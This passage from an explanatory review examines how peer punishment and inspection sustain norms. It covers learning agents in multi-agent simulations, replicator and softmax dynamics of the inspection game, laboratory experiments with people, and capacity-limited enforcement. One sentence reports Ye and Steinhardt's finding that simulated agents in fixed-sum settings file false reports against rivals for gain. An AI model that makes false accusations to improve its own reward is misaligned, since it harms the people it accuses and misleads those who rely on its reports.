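Each agent has a network that chooses its actions and a second network, the classifier, that learns to recognize when agents punish. The classifier estimates whether an agent punished another, based on what that agent saw just before it had the chance. Each agent also applies the classifier to its own decisions about whether to punish. It receives a bonus if it punishes when the classifier's output is at least 0.5, a penalty if it punishes when the output is lower, and neither if it doesn't punish. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. The agents therefore have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but they aren't told what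 that is.

Training gives the punished and the unpunished cases equal total weight, however rare punishment is. The ideal output is therefore above 0.5 whenever punishment is more common in a given situation than on average, even if most such acts go unpunished. Suppose agents punish at 1 percent of all opportunities, but at 3 percent when the other agent is a free-rider. The output for free-riders would be about 0.75, so every agent would start to earn the bonus for punishing them. A slight tendency that arose by chance can then grow into a norm, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a "bandwagon" effect.

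The agents played two games in which cooperating helps the group but lowers the individual's own reward. In the first, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. A colour grows faster the larger its share of the patches, so the group gains by settling on one. But half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and cleaning takes time away from eating. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did and turns grey when the agent eats, so free-riders are easy to spot.

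Punishment in these games is mostly lost time. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the target is hit again while the mark remains, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. Agents with the classifier and the bonus devoted, on average, more than half of the berry patches to one colour, and concentrated on one kind of pollution. In both games they earned more than ordinary learners. These earnings include the losses from punishment but exclude the artificial bonus.

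The agents achieved this by changing whom they punished, not by punishing less. They hit each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game, and more often in the pollution game. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely an agent was to be hit while free-riding and while planting the dominant colour. The classifier widened the difference between these two probabilities, which is in effect the gap between q and f.

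The method does not favour good norms over bad ones. Some populations settled on blue berries, which every agent liked less than red or green. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the bonus then helps maintain that norm.

The norms were also hard to maintain while the classifier kept learning. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped its training after 50 million steps. When they let it continue in the pollution game, rewards rose early and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents that had started to cooperate still received some accidental punishment, so the classifier may have learned to label cooperation as a violation. Alternatively, once enforcement had made free-riding rare, the record contained few examples of anyone punishing it, so the classifier may have stopped labeling it as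 a violation. Freezing the classifier prevents this decline, but it also leaves the agents unable to revise their idea of the norm when circumstances change.

### Learning from what happens to others

Agents could in principle learn about rare sanctions by watching others. In the rare-severe regime of the earlier examples (q = 0.05), 57 percent of learners commit 11 violations without a sanction. An agent that also saw 11 violations by each of seven others would have 88 outcomes to learn from, with only about a 1 percent chance that none led to a sanction, and it would bear only the sanctions on its own violations.

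An ordinary reinforcement learner can't use this information directly, because it updates its estimates only from its own rewards. It needs a further mechanism to connect the other agent's situation with its own.

The classifier's output concerns the agent in view, so it helps its owner decide whom to punish, but the owner still has to learn compliance from the punishments it receives. Observing sanctions therefore speeds up compliance indirectly, by making the punishers more consistent. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained each classifier only on the sanctions its owner had witnessed, the group still earned more than ordinary learners but less than groups with a full public record.

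People also seem to learn how to punish by watching others. Informal rules about how to punish vary considerably between societies, so newcomers must have some way to learn them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations infer general rules and apply them to new violations.

Agents can also learn a norm by watching others comply, without any sanctions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents agents that assume others pursue their own interests while following a shared set of rules. When another agent passes up something they would expect it to want, they treat that as evidence of a rule against taking it.

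The update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent near an apple on someone else's land would take it 40 percent of the time if there were no rule, and 5 percent of the time if there were. Each time an agent leaves such an apple alone, the odds that a rule exists rise by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and each theft divides them by eight. An observer that starts with a 5 percent probability that the rule exists passes 95 percent after seeing agents leave such apples alone 13 times in a row.

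In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a world with apple fields, private territories and a river that needed cleaning. The experienced agents followed five norms, and the newcomer considered 68 possible ones. By the end it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms on average. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learners need to learn norms from sanctions. The comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because their agents start with a list of candidate rules and a model of how the world works, while Köster and colleagues' agents had to learn to recognize berries.

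The newcomer also accepted many rules that did not exist. Of the roughly 13 norms it believed in, only about four (32 percent) were real. Some of the errors were near-duplicates of real norms, such as a slightly different pollution limit for cleaning the river. Others came from coincidence. For instance, the cleaners never let more than 55 percent of the river get dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move under those conditions and concluded that moving was forbidden then. It also doubted a real norm, which required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4.

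Sanctions could correct both kinds of error. A punished farmer would show that the duty to pay was real, and an agent that moved beside a filthy river without punishment would cast doubt on the imaginary rule. But compliance has the advantage that agents can still observe it as evidence when violations, and therefore sanctions, are rare.

Whether a norm survives then depends on how often newcomers see others follow it. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each with a novice when it died. A rule against taking too many apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role, such as cleaning the river, could die out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Only two agents held each role, so a novice had one example to follow, and every ten steps agents reconsidered which norms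 to obey, which often interrupted a long task.

Norms also emerged among three novices with no experienced agents to copy, though many of these norms served no purpose. The novices tried out possible rules, and each took the others' behaviour as evidence that the rules existed.

These agents complied because their designers gave them an internal cost for breaking any norm they believed in, so they could comply even if q were zero. An agent that cared only about its own reward might learn the norms just as fast and use them to predict when others would punish it, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test this. They point out that sanctions in their framework would both provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a reason to follow it, and that researchers could vary these two functions separately.

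### Who pays for the punishing

All the successful punishers so far had a built-in incentive. Köster and colleagues rewarded them with points, and Vinitsky and colleagues gave them a motive to conform. Without such an incentive, each agent has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem.

Suppose an agent in a group of five loses 3 points by punishing a violator, who then behaves better for a while. This improvement is worth B points in total to the four members other than the violator, including the punisher. If they share the benefit equally, the punisher gets B/4, so it gains from punishing only if B is above 12. The group as a whole gains if B is above 3 plus whatever the violator loses. Even when B is above 12, each agent does better if another one punishes. A reinforcement learner also has little in its own experience to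 connect the improvement with its decision to punish, because the benefit comes later and reaches agents that did nothing.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested how much the incentive to punish matters. Populations of five agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents could punish after every round. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 points under the other, for a net gain of 2.

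All populations came to cooperate under the net gain, but none learned to punish or cooperate under the net loss. This held whether agents punished their own partners (direct punishment), agents in games they had not taken part in (third-party punishment), or both.

Agents failed to learn to punish under the first scheme, even though some had other reasons to do so. Punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and in some populations agents chose their partners by reputation. The prospect of a better reputation didn't make up for losing 3 points in these populations, although theorists have proposed that a good reputation can offset the loss from punishing. Direct punishers didn't learn to punish either, even though they played the same partner for ten rounds and could have received some of the benefit themselves. The result comes from one type of learner and one set of payoffs,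 so reputation could still make punishing worthwhile in other settings.

In the scheme with a net gain, agents' behavior developed differently under direct and third-party punishment. Direct punishers at first punished both cooperators and defectors, and defection stayed common until about episode 350 of 2,000. An agent that can't tell the two apart gains from punishing only if more than 10/12 (about 83 percent) of its targets are defectors. Because defection was widespread, agents had many targets they gained from punishing, and they eventually learned to punish only defectors. Cooperation then rose quickly.

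Third-party punishers were better at targeting defectors at the start, so cooperation spread sooner and reached a slightly higher level. But they never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had learned to tell them from cooperators, which would have left some agents with too little practice. In the berry world, the harmless taboo eased the same problem by giving agents more practice.

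| Type of punishment, with a net gain for the punisher | Cooperation at the end | Mistaken punishment at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Slightly lower | Almost none | Highest |
| Third-party | Higher | Some | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Some, with twice the opportunities | Lowest |

The most cooperative populations had the lowest payoffs because punishing a cooperator lowers the two agents' combined payoff by 13 points, while punishing a defector lowers it by only 1 (a gain of 2 and a loss of 3). Mistakenly punishing a few cooperators can therefore cancel the gains from a small increase in cooperation. This makes the compliance rate a poor measure of how well peer sanctioning works unless the points lost to sanctions are counted too.

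As defectors became rare, so did direct punishment, and some agents went back to defecting. In populations with direct punishment but no partner selection, Dasgupta and Musolesi saw small repeated swings between cooperation and free-riding.

The reward that agents lose by punishing also restrains false accusations, so reducing it does not solve the problem of who should bear the loss. Warnakulasuriya et al. (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, note that models usually make punishers lose reward to discourage indiscriminate punishment, but that norms can collapse if too few agents are willing to accept the loss. Köster and colleagues likewise made agents lose a lot of reward for firing so that they would not punish too much. Köster's team and Dasgupta and Musolesi both avoided the dilemma by restoring the lost reward only when the target was guilty. This works well,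 but it requires someone who already knows who broke the rule to restore the reward.

In competitive settings, agents may punish even without a refund. Ye and Steinhardt studied environments with a limited total reward, where one agent's gain is another's loss. If ten agents share a fixed total equally and one is removed, each of the others gains 11 percent. Every agent therefore has a reason to report a rival, but the gain is the same whether or not the rival broke a norm, which helps explain the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Competition can thus raise q without widening the gap between q and f.

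Recent work treats the incentive to punish as an open problem. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) criticizes earlier multi-agent designs for merely adding a punishment action, or for relying on outside help such as a reputation system or an assumption that punishing benefits the punisher. It proposes that agents learn a punishment policy instead. The criticism fits the experiments above, because the designer supplied the punishers' motive in each one.

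When agents write their own rules, they may avoid peer punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on by deliberation with rules that an evolutionary search produced. In 30 deliberation runs across three environments, the agents never proposed that anyone give up resources to punish a peer, although in one environment they could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent. They often mentioned penalties in their rules, but left them to an overseer or to the simulation itself. The evolutionary search did produce a rule for peer punishment. Leaving penalties to an overseer means agents don't have to use their own resources to punish one another, but it works only if the overseer can detect violations.

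## What happens to compliance when inspectors adapt too?

An inspector who is rewarded for catching violators has less reason to inspect as agents learn to comply. If inspections then become rarer, violating becomes attractive again.

### The inspection game

In the inspection game, an agent chooses whether to violate a norm, and an inspector simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The gain g and the severity s mean the same as before. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by k, and catching a violator raises it by r. In the simplest version, an inspection always reveals a violation if there is one and never leads to a mistaken sanction, so q is both the inspection rate and the sanction probability.

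| Agent's payoff, inspector's payoff | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g - s, r - k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, -k | 0, 0 |

In this game, s exceeds g and r exceeds k, so no pair of definite choices is stable. If the agent violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, but then the agent prefers to comply. If the agent complies, the inspector prefers to save the cost of inspecting, and then the agent prefers to violate.

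The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomize, and each will do so only if its two options are equally good. If agents violate at rate x, an inspection earns xr - k on average, which is zero when

x = k/r.

If inspectors inspect at rate q, a violation earns g - qs on average, which is zero when

q = g/s.

These rates form a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both sides randomize and neither can do better by changing only its own rate. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs.

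In both example regimes, the inspection rate q was above the deterrence threshold (0.75 under frequent-mild enforcement and 0.05 under rare-severe enforcement). Inspectors who care only about k and r would not keep inspecting at those rates, because once agents had learned to comply, each inspection would cost k and catch nobody. At equilibrium, q falls to the threshold, which is 0.5 in the first regime and about 0.033 in the second, and violators break even.

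### Why harsher punishment might not reduce violations

In 1989, the political scientist George Tsebelis concluded from this game that a harsher punishment only reduces the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the equilibrium violation rate, k/r, does not depend on the penalty s. If k = 1, r = 5 and the gain is 1, raising the penalty from 2 to 30 cuts inspections from 50 percent to about 3 percent, while the violation rate stays at 20 percent.

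Tsebelis accused earlier writers of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain this in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* as the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed feature of the world. A driver who considers only the probability of being caught overlooks that the police choose where to patrol partly by how people drive. Rauhut and Junker compare this to a penalty kick in football. If a kicker always shoots to their stronger side, the shots become easy to save, so the best mixture of left and right depends on the goalkeeper's options as well as the kicker's.

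The argument depends on what inspectors gain from catching a violator. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a version in which the inspector collects the fine and bears the loss from every undetected violation. If inspections never miss, the equilibrium violation rate is k/s, where s includes the violator's forfeited profit as well as the fine. Harsher punishment reduces violations here because it also makes each catch more valuable to the inspector. With k = 1, raising s from 2 to 30 would cut the violation rate from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

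Tsebelis's conclusion also requires that inspectors cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. Becker's enforcer sets q and keeps to it, so a rate just above g/s deters every risk-neutral agent. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, inspecting at that rate would cost the inspector about kg/s per agent. The inspector loses the same amount on average at the mixed equilibrium, because a fraction k/s of agents violate and each one that escapes costs the inspector g. Commitment would therefore eliminate violations at almost no extra cost. But the commitment is hard to keep, because an inspector who sees no violations can always save money by skipping the next inspection.

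### Why learning can lead to cycles

The equilibrium says nothing about how agents and inspectors would find these rates. Evolutionary game theory describes one possible process with the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Here x is the share of agents who violate and q the share of inspectors who inspect. The average payoff among agents is x(g - qs), so violators do better than average by (1 - x)(g - qs). Multiplying by their share gives the first equation, and the same reasoning for inspectors gives the second:

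dx/dt = x(1 - x)(g - qs)

dq/dt = q(1 - q)(rx - k).

Violations grow while inspections are below g/s, and inspections grow while violations are above k/r. If violations are common and inspections are rare, inspections rise, and once they pass g/s, violations start to fall. When violations drop below k/r, inspecting is no longer worthwhile, so inspections fall too. Eventually they drop below g/s, and violating becomes worthwhile again.

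These swings neither die out nor grow. As Ishikawa and Fontanari show for a slightly more general version, the equations keep one quantity constant:

g ln q + (s - g) ln(1 - q) + k ln x + (r - k) ln(1 - x).

Each starting point fixes the value of this quantity and therefore a closed loop around the equilibrium, which the population follows forever.

The average violation rate over a complete loop is exactly k/r. Dividing the second equation by q(1 - q) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln(q/(1 - q)), the log-odds of an inspection, and leaves rx - k on the right. After a full loop, q returns to its starting value, so the log-odds have no net change. The average of rx - k is therefore zero, and the average of x is k/r. By the same argument, using the first equation, the average probability of inspection is g/s.

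Violation rates with the same average can swing by very different amounts. Take g = 1, k = 1 and r = 5, and start with half of the agents violating and half of the inspectors inspecting. With a penalty of 2, the violation rate swings between about 4 and 50 percent. With a penalty of 30, it falls to about two in a billion and later climbs to 99 percent. It averages 20 percent in both cases. Under the harsher penalty, violations become so rare that inspectors almost completely stop inspecting, and by the time they resume, nearly everyone is violating. The swings are much smaller when the starting rates are close to the equilibrium.

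### Which learners follow these equations

The replicator dynamics can describe a single learner as well as a population whose members copy or replace one another. An agent using Cross learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning rules, keeps a probability for each action instead of a value estimate. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. If the agent violates and receives reward u, it changes its probability of violating from x to x + αu(1 - x). If it complies and receives u, the probability falls to x - αux.

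The agent violates with probability x and complies with probability 1 - x. Writing u_V and u_C for the average rewards of violating and complying, the expected change is

αx(1 - x)u_V - α(1 - x)xu_C = αx(1 - x)(u_V - u_C).

Apart from the constant α and the scaling of rewards, this is the replicator equation. A single step can move x in the wrong direction, but when α is small, many steps pass before x changes much, so the randomness averages out.

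Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that under certain conditions a version of a learning model from 1950s psychology approaches the replicator dynamics as its steps become small and frequent. When those conditions fail, an additional effect appears, which they call probability matching, psychologists' term for choosing options in proportion to how often they succeed. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the corresponding result for two Cross learners playing against each other, that their path converges to that of the two-player replicator dynamics as α goes to zero.

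Severity also affects these learners through the scaling of rewards. If s = 30, rewards run from -29 to 1, and scaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives a sanction a score of 0, complying about 0.97 and an escape 1. A score of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent does not react to a sanction. It learns to comply only because complying reliably earns reinforcement and violating sometimes doesn't. Raising s from 2 to 30 also shrinks the advantage of an escape over complying from 1/2 to 1/30.

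The approximation is less reliable over long periods. According to Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, results of this kind can approximate a learning process over any finite stretch of time. They do not show that a real learner would circle forever. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator equations when the steps are tiny. With larger steps, the models could behave very differently, even in simple games with two actions. It is therefore reasonable to expect cycles from slow learners, but fast learners need a separate analysis.

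### How exploration restores the effect of severity

Softmax choice adds a term to the equations. With inverse temperature β, violations follow

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[g - qs - (1/β) ln(x/(1 - x))],

and inspections have the same extra term. The term pulls each side towards choosing at random, and the pull is strongest when one action has almost disappeared. If β is very large, the term vanishes and the original equations return.

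Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that with any amount of this exploration, players in two-player, two-action games converge to a resting point instead of cycling endlessly. The inspection game is one of the games in which one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. These games have only one resting point, and the players reach it from any starting mixture. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, extended the result to networks of any number of players with opposed interests and showed that convergence is exponentially fast when everyone explores.

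At the resting point, each side's behaviour fits the softmax formula:

x = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(g - qs)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(rx - k))).

Solving these two equations for the earlier example, with g = 1, k = 1 and r = 5, gives the following rates.

| | Violations, s = 2 | Inspections, s = 2 | Violations, s = 30 | Inspections, s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (much exploration) | 39% | 72% | 0.1% | 27% |
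| β = 5 | 22% | 63% | 8% | 5% |
| β = 50 (little exploration) | 20% | 51% | 19% | 3% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 20% | 50% | 20% | 3% |

Harsher penalties reduce violations whenever both sides explore. In Tsebelis's equilibrium, inspectors are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so they can inspect less without any change in the violation rate. Softmax inspectors inspect less only if the violation rate falls. If a harsher penalty left violations unchanged, inspections would also stay the same, and violating would be less attractive than before, so agents would violate less. Violations must therefore fall, by a lot if inspectors respond weakly to the violation rate and by very little if they respond sharply.

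Unlike real learners, the agents in Kianercy and Galstyan's equations sample their actions and work out the average reward of each before every update, so they keep learning about actions they rarely choose. Under a simple value update, an agent learns only about the actions it takes, so the hot stove effect can hold violations down long after inspectors have relaxed.

### People in the inspection game

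Rauhut and Junker tested Tsebelis's prediction with 196 participants in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz, then kept one role for 30 periods. In every period, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector was assigned a different potential thief and could pay 5 points to inspect that person, earning 10 points for catching a theft.

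The penalty changed halfway through the 30 periods, rising from 6 to 25 points in the first experiment and falling from 25 to 6 in the second. Since k/r is 5/10, theory predicted that half of the potential thieves would steal under either penalty. It predicted an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83 percent, under the mild penalty and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the severe one.

| | Predicted | Penalty rises | Penalty falls |
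|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The ranges cover the middle half of the 15 period averages. Inspectors inspected less under the severe penalty, as Tsebelis expected, but the change was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, and that effect was statistically stronger.

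Neither side earned as much as it could have. Under the mild penalty, with an inspection rate of 55 percent, a theft earned 5 - 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points on average. Under the severe penalty, with an inspection rate of 40 percent, a theft lost 5 points on average, yet more than a third of the potential thieves stole in most periods.

Rauhut and Junker simulated two kinds of imperfect learner to explain this. Both estimate what the other side will do by taking a plain average of all their past experience. In the bounded learning model, each agent mixes that estimate with a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the best choice given the result. In the bounded decision-making model, the estimate is accurate but the choice is noisy. The agent calculates the payoff of violating or inspecting, rescales it to between -1 and 1, mixes it with a random number from the same range, and violates or inspects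 if the result is positive.

A weight ω sets how much of the mixture is random. When ω is zero, the two models are identical, and the simulated theft and inspection rates swing widely around the equilibrium, with averages close to the theoretical predictions. Even a little noise makes the swings much smaller. At full noise, a bounded learner's estimate of the inspection rate is just a random number, and it steals whenever that number falls below g/s. This happens 83 percent of the time under the mild penalty and 20 percent under the severe one, whereas the noisy decision-maker steals half the time under either penalty.

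The bounded decision-making model matched the human data well at about 50 percent noise. The bounded learning model did not reproduce the observed combinations of theft and inspection at any noise level. Rauhut and Junker nevertheless conclude that people are bounded in both decision-making and learning, which goes further than their comparison supports. They also acknowledge that the simulation results depend on their choice of noise.

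The softmax equations give similar results. With β = 0.1 per point, they predict 55 percent theft and 51 percent inspection under the mild penalty, and 34 and 46 percent under the severe one. The model wasn't fitted to the data and matches it only roughly, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact form of the noise, as long as people respond to payoffs gradually instead of switching completely to the better option.

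Fifteen periods is also a short time to test a claim about the long run. The simulations that reproduced the equilibrium averaged over 1,000 periods. Even in the noiseless model, violations should fall at first when a penalty rises, because inspectors need time to notice that they are catching fewer people. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that severity matters to people who have just encountered a new penalty, but weaker evidence that the effect would last.

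### When chance eliminates a strategy

Ishikawa and Fontanari describe another way severity can matter again. The replicator equations assume an infinite population, so violating can fall to a rate of two in a billion without disappearing. In a population of 1,000, a rate that low means nobody violates, and if people only copy one another, violating can never return.

The simulated citizens and inspectors learn by imitation. At each step, the program randomly picks two pairs, each with one citizen and one inspector, and each pair plays the game once. The first citizen may copy the second citizen's strategy if the second earned more, and the first inspector may copy the second under the same rule. The chance of copying is the difference in payoff divided by the largest gain that anyone in either population could make by switching strategy. In a finite population, this process must end with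 all citizens using the same strategy.

In the main simulations, 1,000 citizens faced 100 inspectors, with k = 1 and r = 4. At the start, half the citizens violated and half the inspectors inspected. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how often violations died out. With a fixed gain, violations almost always died out when the penalty was very high or barely above the gain, and died out least often when it was in between.

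Very severe and very light penalties both eliminate violations, but in different ways. A severe penalty brings the violation rate so close to zero during the first cycle that chance removes the last violators. A light penalty deters violations only if it follows almost every one, so the inspection rate climbs to nearly 100 percent, and chance then removes the last inspectors who don't inspect. Inspection is now permanent, which makes violating slightly worse than complying, so violations slowly die out.

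Part of the effect of severe penalties comes from how the model sets the probability of copying. With g = 4 and s = 10, the largest gain from switching is 6, so an inspector who lost 1 point inspecting a compliant citizen copies an idle colleague with probability 1/6. With s = 100, the largest gain is 96 and the probability falls to 1/96. The harsher penalty makes inspectors 16 times slower to give up inspecting, although it does not affect their earnings. Ishikawa and Fontanari say that the benefit of severe penalties depends on this slowness. They justify the rule as putting both populations on a common scale, but real inspectors have no obvious reason to adjust more slowly because someone else's fine went up.

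The results also depend on strategies disappearing permanently. Suppose everyone complies and every inspector inspects. Each inspector would save money by stopping, but has no idle colleague to copy. If one inspector tried stopping, that inspector would be better off, others would follow, and violating would eventually become worthwhile again. In the replicator equations, all four states in which each population uses only one strategy are unstable in this way.

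Learners can get stuck on an action even if they don't imitate each other. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner's policy stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. Greedy value learners can stop violating permanently after one severe sanction. But each agent gets stuck separately, possibly on a different action, so the population need not end up uniform.

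Learners that keep exploring don't get stuck all doing the same thing. If 1,000 agents each violate on 2.5 percent of steps through exploration, about 25 are violating at any time. Kianercy and Galstyan showed that the states in which everyone does the same thing are unstable for softmax learners with any amount of exploration.

The softmax equations reproduce only part of the pattern in Ishikawa and Fontanari's results. With g = 4, k = 1, r = 4 and β = 5, violations settle at about 42 percent when the penalty is 4.2, 23 percent when it is 10, and 10 percent when it is 100. Under the lightest penalty, inspectors inspect 97 percent of the time, but the expected loss from a violation is so small that softmax agents still commit it often. The advantage of light penalties therefore depends on imitation. Severe penalties still reduce violations, but here the reason is that inspectors respond gradually.

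The same test casts doubt on another result, for populations with very few inspectors. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, a small inspector population adapts much faster than the citizens do. If violations start below k/r, all inspectors quickly learn not to inspect, and eventually all citizens violate. If violations start above k/r, all inspectors soon inspect and violations die out. The values of g and s make no difference to the outcome.

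Softmax learners with these payoffs would reach the same resting point wherever they started, though a population that explores little could stay near its first extreme for a long time. The model's small inspector population also differs from an overstretched police force, because every citizen who plays still meets an inspector. Having few inspectors affects how fast they adapt but doesn't limit how many citizens they can check, so the model leaves out other effects of limited enforcement capacity.

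### Do potential violators notice when inspectors adapt?

Tsebelis's argument requires agents to respond to changes in the inspection rate as well as the penalty. That is difficult when agents can see the penalty but not the inspections, as is common with fines and audits. An agent might take a higher fine as a sign that the authorities are serious and will inspect more, or equally that they are relying on the fine to save money on inspections.

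Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured what enforcers did and what potential offenders expected. They ran an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, with higher probabilities costing more. Anyone caught had to give back the 1,500 points and pay a sanction of 100 to 1,900 points.

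The potential offender knew the sanction but not the detection probability. The third member of the group chose the sanction in one treatment, the enforcer chose both the sanction and the detection probability in another, and a computer drew the sanction at random in the remaining one. Before deciding whether to take the money, potential offenders said which detection probability they expected at each possible sanction, and a correct answer could earn them a bonus.

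Enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument predicts, but only when a person, rather than chance, had set the sanction. Friehe and colleagues suggest that enforcers value catching an offender more when the sanction is larger, provided that someone meant it to be large. In the inspection game, r would then rise with s, and harsher sanctions would reduce violations even at equilibrium.

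But unlike inspectors in the usual inspection game, enforcers in their experiment earned nothing for catching someone, so anyone interested only in points would have chosen the lowest detection probability every time. The groups also played only once, so nobody had a chance to learn. There is little evidence on severe sanctions as well, because people chose the highest one in only 4 of the 151 groups where a person set the sanction.

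Potential offenders did not notice the connection. On average, those in the two treatments with deliberate sanctions expected detection to be only about 3 percentage points higher at the highest sanction than at the lowest. Across all treatments, 34 percent expected detection to rise with the sanction and 33 percent expected it to fall, so these views cancelled out in the average. The rest expected no change or gave answers with no clear pattern.

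The sanction still deterred people directly. Among those who expected a low chance of detection when another participant had set the sanction, the estimates imply that about 74 percent took the money at a sanction of 100, 48 percent at 700 and 32 percent at 1,300. This makes sense even if people inferred nothing about inspections from the sanction. A caught offender lost the 1,500 points as well as the sanction, so at a sanction of 100, taking the money lost points on average only if the chance of detection was above 94 percent, which was higher than any the enforcer could choose. At a sanction of 1,300, that threshold fell to 54 percent.

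If people and learning agents cannot infer inspection rates from penalties, they have to learn about changes from experience. Suppose inspectors respond to a penalty of 30 by cutting their inspection rate from 5 percent to the equilibrium rate of 3.3 percent. An agent would need to commit nearly 600 violations before the expected difference in the number of sanctions was twice the size of ordinary chance variation. Until then, the penalty could easily keep the agent complying while inspectors saved money, which slow learning makes possible even though it cannot happen in equilibrium.

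## When does a whole population settle on compliance?

A population has converged when its violation rate, x, stays close to one value and returns there after a small disturbance. It can converge to full compliance, where x is zero or the small rate that exploration alone produces, to a stable mixture, where some agents comply and others violate, or to a collapse, where nearly everyone violates. A population can also cycle instead of converging, as agents and inspectors can in the inspection game.

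When violations hold steady at 20 percent, each agent might violate a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the agents might always violate while the rest always comply. An enforcer could deal with the constant violators one by one, but would have no particular agents to target if all of them violated equally often.

Which outcome a population reaches depends largely on how the sanction probability q changes as violations become more common. Under the replicator dynamics,

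dx/dt = x(1 - x)(g - q(x)s),

where q(x) is the sanction probability when a share x of the agents violate. Violations stop growing or shrinking wherever q(x) equals the deterrence threshold, g/s. If q rises with x at that point, a few extra violations bring more sanctions and push x back down, so the mixture is stable. If q falls with x, a few extra violations make violating safer and x moves further away. The mixture is then a tipping point, with compliance spreading on one side of it and violation on the other.

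Inspectors who earn a reward for each catch tend to inspect more when violations are common, so q rises with x, though with a delay that can produce cycles. When an enforcer has a fixed number of inspectors, cells or hours, q falls as x rises, because each violator uses up capacity that could have gone to another.

### One hundred agents and fifteen sanctions

Suppose 100 agents can each gain 1 by violating a norm, and the penalty is 4, so the deterrence threshold is 0.25. The enforcer can sanction at most 15 violators a round, chosen at random. When V > 15 agents violate the norm, each is sanctioned with probability q = 15/V, so a violator gains 1 - 60/V on average.

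| Violators | Sanction probability | Average reward of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 1 | -3 |
| 30 | 0.5 | -1 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.19 | +0.25 |
| 100 | 0.15 | +0.4 |

When there are fewer than 60 violators, violating loses reward on average, so agents switch to complying. Each switch raises q for the remaining violators, until everyone complies. Above 60, violating gains reward on average, and each new violator slightly increases that gain for the rest. The same agents under the same enforcer can therefore end up in full compliance or in collapse, depending only on how many violate at the start. The enforcer imposes 15 sanctions every round in the collapse and none under full compliance.

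In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) describes common offences as "swamping" the enforcement system and observes that offenders, like prey animals, find safety in numbers. Economists have found the same pattern in formal models. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) show that multiple equilibria arise naturally when an authority chooses its enforcement resources in advance and can't expand them once offending has begun.

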